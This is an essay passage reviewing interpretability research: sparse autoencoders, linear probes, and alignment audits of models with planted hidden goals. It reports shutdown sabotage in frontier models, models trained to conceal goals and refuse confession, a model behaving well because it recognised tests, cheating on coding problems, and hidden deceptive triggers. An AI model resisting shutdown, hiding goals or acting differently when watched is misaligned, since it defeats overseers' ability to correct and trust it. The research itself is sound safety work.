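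The best reply came from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They started from two assumptions rather than a definition of a feature: that a model builds each representation by adding up at most *K* directions from a much larger set, and that those directions can be recovered from the sum. They then proved that, if the inputs are varied enough, this set is unique in a strong sense. No other set of directions can describe every input exactly using fewer than *K* at a time, and any smaller set needs at least 2*K* for some inputs.

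They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is useful until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which requires "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better as soon as one appears without the other.

If the assumption holds, the features are whatever the unique dictionary contains, and Segerie's complaint about definitions is much weaker. But Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist, and that a sceptic could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. The requirement for varied inputs is also hard to meet, because every combination of *K* features has to occur. In an example from the DeepMind researcher's essay, a model represents coloured shapes with three features for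 colour and three for shape. No shape is both red and blue, so some combinations never occur and the requirement isn't met. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each coloured shape, could then describe each input with one entry instead of two, but it would miss that the model handles colour and shape separately.

### Dangerous wholes made of harmless parts

Two more of Segerie's objections concern the assembly premise. He argued that a model is dangerous because of a high-level ability, such as hacking, or awareness of its own situation. That awareness probably involves knowing the date, the model's location and what its users need. Each piece of knowledge would pass an inspection, and removing them would make the model less useful.

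In his essay, Olah treats the list of features as a foundation for studying larger structures, much as anatomists study organs as well as cells. Features often come in families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language, and a researcher who understands the pattern doesn't have to examine every member separately. In image models, Olah's collaborators had found that related neurons tend to connect to one another, which might make it possible to map a network's regions. If there is a region for situational awareness, an inspector could examine it as a whole.

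Most of his examples came from image models, and he thought superposition was hiding similar structure in language models. The inspector would also have to recognise a dangerous region, which is the problem of the gun feature at a larger scale.

Segerie's other objection is that harm can come from the way a model interacts with its surroundings, even if no single part of it is dangerous. The strongest reply is to limit the claim to deliberate failures, as Olah does. A model that misleads someone on purpose presumably has to represent, at that moment, both the truth and the belief it is trying to create. This limit excludes accidents, as well as a model that has no plan to seize power yet because it has never had the chance. Researchers could monitor the model for such a plan while it is in use, but the original appeal of an inventory was that it would show in advance whether the model was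 safe.

### How much SAEs capture

In 2023 Segerie also doubted that anyone could make an inventory of a model's features. Because of superposition, researchers would have to search through sets of neurons or all possible directions, which he considered computationally hopeless. Researchers had already used software to label the neurons in image models, but he saw no sign that this had made those models safer.

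SAEs made the search look much more feasible. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* described how an SAE split the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. By January 2024 the company's researchers were studying a model with eight layers. They reported on their site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they kept finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found them all. The dictionary of 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet followed in May.

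This surprised Segerie, whose friends had tried the general idea without success. He conceded that he had been too confident and that enumerative safety could turn out to be where interpretability was heading. But he pointed out that the Claude dictionaries accounted for only about 65% of the variance in the activations. Explained variance is a standard score for SAEs:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

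A score of 65% means the copy lacks 35% of the variation. Segerie thought a model rebuilt from such copies would be very poor. Anthropic's team speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find, partly because the model could recall facts for which nobody had found a feature.

A longer list of features doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. Leo Gao has noted that a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every example in the data, which would let it reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. Evidence also suggests that larger dictionaries leave some of the error untouched. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Large SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as small ones. A linear function of the activation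 could predict about half of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma, the part it couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew.

When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on only the persistent part of the error, it reconstructed that part poorly and its features were harder to interpret. If the error had consisted of ordinary features that the original dictionary was too small to include, the new SAE should have found them. This is the most direct evidence against the decomposition premise, at least in the form that SAEs assume, though nobody knows whether the error would remain in dictionaries far larger than those tested.

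Scores have risen in some settings. In a 2026 comparison on the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, a fully trained SAE explained about 85% of the variance. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for Claude, because the models differ and because using more features at a time can raise an SAE's score.

### Whether separate runs find the same features

If a model has one true set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama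 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one run. With nine SAEs trained on a smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, so any single SAE had missed features that people could have understood. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

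Two dictionaries can differ and both describe the same activation exactly. In a layer with three neurons, for example, the activation (1, 0, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), and also of (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both descriptions use two features, but the cosine similarity between a direction in one pair and a direction in the other is only 0.25. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many top-k SAEs can reconstruct activations along a single line perfectly in this way. Standard SAEs have a penalty on the size of feature activations, which would favour a single entry pointing along the line, but top-k SAEs don't. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the penalty agreed with each other more than top-k SAEs did.

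Later studies were more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature from one training run had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features mattered most to the model's predictions, which barely changed even when many unstable ones were removed. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

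Peng and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that SAEs of increasing size should find the most common features first and then keep them. They used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers so that, for example, a search engine can compare texts. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 entries had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 entries. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs, apparently split into narrower ones, and returned in still larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

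These results make it hard to argue that SAE features are arbitrary, but they are much weaker evidence that an inventory of them would be complete. The 4,000 entries in the small SAEs are only about 3% of the number in the largest, and according to the theory they are the most common ones. In GPT-2, the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Their average effect on the model was small over ordinary text, but the same would be true of a feature that matters only once, in an emergency.

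### High scores from partly random SAEs

No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known features. They generated activations from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, top-k, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

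When all 3,200 features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only three. So failure isn't inevitable, but explained variance alone could not have shown how many features were missing.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones on real models. One restricted version started with random directions in its dictionary and let each turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which still leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing what a model knows. The comparison doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, but it does show that good scores aren't enough to establish that a dictionary is the right one.

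Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had instead trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. But the features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while the later layers of trained models had more abstract ones. A feature scores well if it is easy to describe, and a feature that fires on a single token is very easy to describe.

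### A feature that never fires

Even an SAE that reconstructed its test data perfectly could miss features that the data never activates, and this is the most serious gap for enumerative safety. Suppose that, for the two-neuron layer that stores French, dogs and code, none of the text used to train or test the SAE contains code. A dictionary with two entries, (1, 0) for French and (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs, can then reconstruct every activation from that text exactly. Its explained variance is 100%, so the list looks complete even though it has no entry for code.

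Then someone gives the model a piece of code, and the activation is (−0.5, −0.87). It points away from both entries, and an SAE can't use negative amounts of a feature, so its best reconstruction sets both coefficients to zero. Its description of the code is then the same as for a text with none of the three properties.

Segerie made the same point about models that turn deceptive when they encounter a hidden trigger, such as the year 2024. An SAE trained only on text without the trigger wouldn't reveal this behaviour. Inspectors most want to find dangerous features that activate only in unusual situations, but nothing in ordinary data would lead an SAE to learn them.

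Very rare features are nearly as hard to find. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs for real models on 500 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 39% chance of appearing in that much text. Even a feature that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects the score, since it accounts for roughly 0.000005% of the variance if about 20 equally strong features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues raised the general problem in 2022, writing that claims about safety need explanations that hold for all the data a model might receive, including data unlike its training data.

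A partial list can still show that a model has a particular feature, such as one that makes it insert vulnerabilities into the programs it writes. A jump in reconstruction error could also indicate that the model is doing something the list doesn't cover. In the two-neuron example, the error jumps from zero to 100% when the code arrives. Such a jump would be harder to detect in a large model, because SAEs there leave a substantial error on ordinary text too.

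If SAEs find features in order of how common they are in the training data, as Peng and colleagues theorize, researchers could also use them to search for a particular rare feature. They would train an SAE on text where the feature is common, such as transcripts of people deceiving one another, and then look for the feature in the circuits that produce the model's answers. But they would have to decide in advance which danger to look for, and the complete inventory was supposed to reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

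## Whether methods that use a model's internals beat simpler ones

An incomplete list of features would still be worth having if it helped people do a useful task better than simpler methods do. Segerie argued in 2023 that this would rarely happen. Since 2025, researchers have tested his claim by comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods on the same tasks.

A "simpler method" can be a black-box method or a plainer way of reading the same activations. The two best-known studies compared SAEs with the second kind.

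### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful requests even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe can use anything that separates its training examples, including accidental cues. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to rely on meaningful concepts such as violence, and therefore to work better on jailbreaks absent from its training data.

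They used activations from one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The roughly 4,000 training prompts included four kinds of jailbreak, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hard test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new kinds of jailbreak and two new kinds of harmless prompt that looked harmful.

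The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the hard test. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about twenty features fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the hard test, where the researchers had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

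Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction of each activation, which removed the limit on the number of features. These probes scored less than 0.001 below the ordinary probe on the training data, but 0.048 below it on the hard test, where they put roughly one more pair in twenty in the wrong order. The SAE had discarded information the probe needed for the hard test.

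The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data, a benefit these scores don't measure. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this cue and others before the comparison, which presumably made the ordinary probe more reliable too.

### A test on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit SAEs badly, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 datasets. Each had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The paper compared probes on 16 or 128 SAE features with five baselines that used the activations directly, including an ordinary linear probe.

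When researchers try many methods, one may come out ahead on the final test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who chooses the one that does best on validation data and only then measures it on the test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes in the quiver. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

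| Difficulty | How the team created it | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as two training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | One answer made up as little as 5% of the data | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

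Validation data would have been unreliable under label noise and distribution shift, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

In one failure under distribution shift, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the team translated them into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature detected some English words, but a researcher who read only its label could have thought it represented the general concept.

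Several promising results disappeared when the team improved the baselines. SAE probes that used the whole text beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when the probes also used only the last token. When the baselines could use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The team also used an SAE feature to discover that the AI-written passages in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. It later found the same flaw by checking which tokens most activated an ordinary probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels wrote that the SAE route was still considerably easier, because websites already offer labelled features to browse.

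The one advantage SAEs kept was on mislabelled data. A panel of language models classified about a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset as wrong. On those sentences, a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. The SAE had learned the feature without those labels, so their errors could not have distorted it.

One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines in this test. An ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak signals, while the SAE probe had at most 128 features, all from a layer chosen because it suited the baselines. This objection is a good reason not to treat the results as proof that SAE features are wrong. But even an SAE that describes a model's concepts correctly can be a poor way to find the things people want to detect.

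### Why better copies did not make better tools

Before these studies, researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, and newer designs did better on that measure. But when Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones were only slightly better for probing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

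Larger signals count for more in reconstruction error, which is averaged over ordinary text. Size matters much less for a probe, which can multiply a faint signal by a large weight. Suppose harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a layer's activations. An SAE could explain the other 99.9% and lose the part the probe needs, while one that explained only 80% might keep it. Google DeepMind later acknowledged that perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic, but that nobody knew how to use a smaller error to predict what an SAE could do.

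### Probes also read internals

Linear probes use activations too, so these results don't show that looking inside a model is useless. They show that it didn't help to first break the activations into a dictionary of features, an extra step that takes a lot of compute. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how good the ordinary probes were and expected developers to find many uses for them as monitors that need little compute.

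Developers have since pursued that idea. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists probes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each a linear classifier or small neural network applied to the activations. It also describes systems that use probes as a first filter that needs little compute, as Nanda had suggested.

Newer comparisons have mostly favoured ordinary probes too. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested whether probes could read an AI agent's decisions about using tools. In both models, probes on raw activations beat SAE probes on every reported measure. The paper still recommends SAE probes for fields such as finance, where someone may have to find out why an alarm went off. *GateWatch* (2026) looks for a way to get readable rules without computing all of an SAE's features, but its most accurate probe offers no readable rule.

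Ordinary probes also have weaknesses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that superposition can make a linear probe fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A probe that scores almost perfectly on two unfamiliar jailbreaks may therefore still fail on a third.

A successful probe may also reveal nothing that the text doesn't. Anyone who reads a harmful request can see that it is harmful, and the activations may just be a convenient summary of it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) proposes checking this by comparing monitors that receive the activations from when the model produced its answer with monitors that receive other activations from the same model. If both do equally well, the monitor isn't relying on anything special about the original computation. This matters for safety because the main reason to look inside a model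 is to learn what its output doesn't show.

### Reading the reasoning and editing the prompt

Sometimes the text a model writes is enough to understand its behaviour. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. People worried that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated the sabotage in Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining the model's activations.

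The model had to request the problems one at a time. With the third problem came a warning that the next request would shut it down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately, and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
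| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers guessed that it failed because two instructions conflicted, so they changed the prompt to state which took priority, and compliance rose to 100%. It was also 100% when they kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the task, which removed the conflict. The clarified prompt also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

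The experiment was an easy and convincing way to find out what drove the behaviour, but it was less conclusive about what the model might do elsewhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. One critic argued that the reasoning itself was the danger, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its task could apply the same logic to almost any goal, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step. Someone replied that protecting one task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of such a drive. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

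The remedy also doesn't work on every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording of the instruction also affected the results, which supports part of the DeepMind team's explanation.

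### When a model's explanations are missing or false

The DeepMind team got its hypothesis from reasoning that turned out to be informative. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested what happens when a model's explanations can't be trusted. They trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules, such as one that depends on whether oversight is low and logging is off. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict the others. The table gives its accuracy:

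| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching works backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It performed best when explanations were missing or false, and its lead over using the decisions alone grew to about ten percentage points when the investigator saw only three decisions. It is related to the saliency maps that Hendrycks and Hiscott had listed among the field's failures.

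SAE features didn't help because they reflected what was in the input, whether or not the rule used it. When Zhong and colleagues used the features to predict which parts of the input mattered to a decision, the predictions were no better than chance. Relevance patching did help, which is good evidence that internals can add something when a model misdescribes itself, though the rules were artificial and the gain was modest.

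A test on behaviour that nobody had planted was more discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and work out its cause by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs caused the error. When the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

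The researchers then asked another AI to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with SAEs, natural-language autoencoders or activation oracles (which answer questions about a model's activations) than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

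Similar tools had helped investigators find traits that researchers had planted through narrow fine-tuning, where a planted concept often stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the tools change activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment the AI was supposed to predict. Editing a prompt could also reveal every cause in their test. The result is therefore weaker evidence about steering, or about motives that no edit would reveal.

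### Finding what nobody was looking for

An SAE can find features that researchers weren't looking for, whereas a probe has to be trained to detect something they chose in advance. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues described features they came across while using SAEs to study why models make up facts. One feature in Gemma 2 was active for names the model could give correct facts about, such as the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for names it couldn't, such as the invented film *20 Angry Men*. Both features also worked for athletes, songs and cities.

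The features affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it refused to answer almost every question in a test set about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The SAEs came from the model before its chat training, so that training apparently reused an existing mechanism.

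Google DeepMind considers this kind of discovery the best use of SAEs. It advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead. But even a surprising discovery may have been possible without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, which named the same cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Nobody has reported a similar check for the entity features.

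SAE probes have also beaten other probes on a practical task. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes detecting names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the classifiers had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes generalized from synthetic to real messages much better than the other probes did, and Rakuten deployed them.

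Goodfire suggested several reasons why its result differed from earlier ones, including a larger difference between training and real data, a smaller dictionary, and the use of Japanese. On English data alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. The company was testing its own speciality, but it also reported that a smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another.

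The study also compared a probe with black-box use of the same model, Llama 3.1. When asked to find the personal information, Llama scored 51% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. An SAE probe on its activations scored 96%. Much larger models could do the job from a prompt, but at 10 to 500 times the cost. Llama was a separate model that only read the messages, so its activations were a good source of information about the text but revealed nothing about the agent that Rakuten was protecting.

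### Where each kind of method has won

Black-box methods have done best when a model's reasoning or explanations are informative and investigators can rerun the model with a different prompt. Fine-tuning a small separate model is also hard to beat when the task is fixed and the evidence is in the text. Ordinary probes have done best when people know what they want to detect, have good examples of it, and need to check a lot of text with little compute.

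SAEs have beaten simpler methods in a narrower set of cases, when the labels were wrong, the training data differed greatly from real use, or nobody yet knew what to look for. Segerie's claim therefore holds up fairly well for SAEs, but not for every use of internals. Relevance patching helped when models gave false explanations of their behaviour, and steering helped Anthropic when Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently because it recognised a test. In both cases the model's own words were unreliable, as they would be for an auditor examining a deceptive model.

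## What interpretability has added to safety audits of AI models

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies. An auditor doesn't need a complete list of the model's features, because one clue can be enough if there is another way to check it. Of the modest aims for interpretability, auditing has the most evidence behind it, because researchers can plant a problem in a model and see whether other people find it.

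### The search for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal.

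*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers planted this goal in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious research paper attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The documents listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences from the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned the goal as well as the 47 trained behaviors.

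The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searches of the training data.

The same three teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show which made the difference. The data contained the answer in plain English, and Nanda pointed out that some of the solutions amounted to searching it. Using an SAE can be a way of searching the data too, because the passages that most activate a feature for reward model flaws can come directly from the invented documents.

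A later experiment at Anthropic supports his caveat. Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to an AI investigator. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the investigator could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. This matters for real audits because a model could pick up a bad goal even if no document in its training data describes that goal.

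### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the test result of 0%

The four teams knew there was something to find, but Anthropic didn't know whether there was when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. It might have become safer, or it might have been behaving well because it thought someone was watching.

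Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to make the model less likely to treat the audit as a test. They recorded its activations on two prompts, only one of which described a test, and subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector that roughly represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the audit, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. A single contrasting pair of prompts worked better than the other ways they tried to find such a vector.

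This is probably the clearest case in which studying a model's internals changed what its developer knew about it shortly before release. The work didn't require a dictionary of features or a circuit, but black-box methods might not have done the same, since a prompt that insists a situation is real may only make a model more suspicious.

Subtracting the vector could also have caused the misbehaviour directly, perhaps because the vector represents more than the researchers intended. Text about tests often implies that one should be careful and follow the rules, so a vector taken from such text may contain some of that caution. Subtracting it would then make the model less careful as well as less suspicious.

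The subtraction may also go too far. When Casademunt and Juang removed a concept during fine-tuning, they set its strength to exactly zero. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't guarantee that. If the strength of "this is a test" is 0.5 and the researchers subtract 1, the result is −0.5, a value that may never occur in ordinary use.

Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but it couldn't rule out that this particular vector also removes caution. A better check would be to make the tests more convincing and see whether misbehaviour rises without steering. Until someone does that, the 8% is good evidence that the 0% depended on something fragile, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

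### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single model can suit one auditing method by chance, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted fourteen behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, either with a milder method that taught it better replies or with a harsher one that also penalised confessions directly.

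The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool sixteen times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
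| Writing as the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of another AI's tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In the second, which comes from the exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer. All three are meant to get around the model's training to keep quiet when it replies as an assistant. They helped only when a second AI wrote a wide variety of prompts. On its own, the investigator did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

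Tools that use a model's internals helped with only one group, models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the harsher training, the tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, even though these models had been trained only to stop confessing, not to evade interpretability tools. The drop is small, but an auditor can't assume a tool will still help once a developer has trained a model not to confess.

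Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at individual cases. In one group of models, the investigator found a bias against regulating AI in one of sixteen runs without extra tools, eight with an SAE, and fifteen when prefilling with a helper. The SAE helped because features about AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about policy. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, and none of the internal tools helped with it. When this model had to write as the user, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies.

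The comparison isn't entirely even. The SAE and two other internal tools showed the investigator what happened inside the model on fifty fixed, general prompts, while the best black-box tools used new prompts written for the investigation. A model that behaves oddly only towards Anthropic's staff may show no unusual activations on prompts that don't mention Anthropic. The plain black-box tools also did no better than chat, so some of the best tools' advantage came from the helper, and an internal tool with its own helper might do better.

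The investigator also wasted time on bad leads, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. These false admissions make it more plausible that steering could have produced some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour. In other runs the investigator had good evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles.

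All 56 models got their behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave traces that stand out, so tools that examine a model's internals may be less effective at detecting problems that develop gradually during ordinary training.

### Putting activations into words

An SAE gives an investigator a list of features to interpret, and in AuditBench the interpretation often failed. Two newer methods produce sentences instead.

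An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, in which it has to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. Given this model's activations, the oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. In AuditBench, oracles were one of the two strongest internal tools, and they found the bias against regulation in fourteen of sixteen runs.

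When an oracle answers correctly, it is hard to tell how it got the answer. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. In that case, an auditor could get the same answer more easily by reading the transcript. The wording of a question can also suggest the answer, so an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may be guessing.

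A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text without being given a question. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for minimising the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. An SAE minimises the same error, but represents the activation as a list of coefficients instead of an English description.

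This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Early attempts sometimes produced garbled text that still let the second model rebuild the activation well. The researchers avoided this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the second model seems to rely on their meaning rather than a hidden code.

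The descriptions often contain false details. Given a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, the first model quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Given a passage about Korean history, it could name a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, because there is no record of a model's reasoning to check the other claims against.

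The method may also miss things that a model represents but can't describe. The researchers mention hidden triggers, which other tools can detect even when the model seems unable to describe them.

### A second attempt at the planted goal

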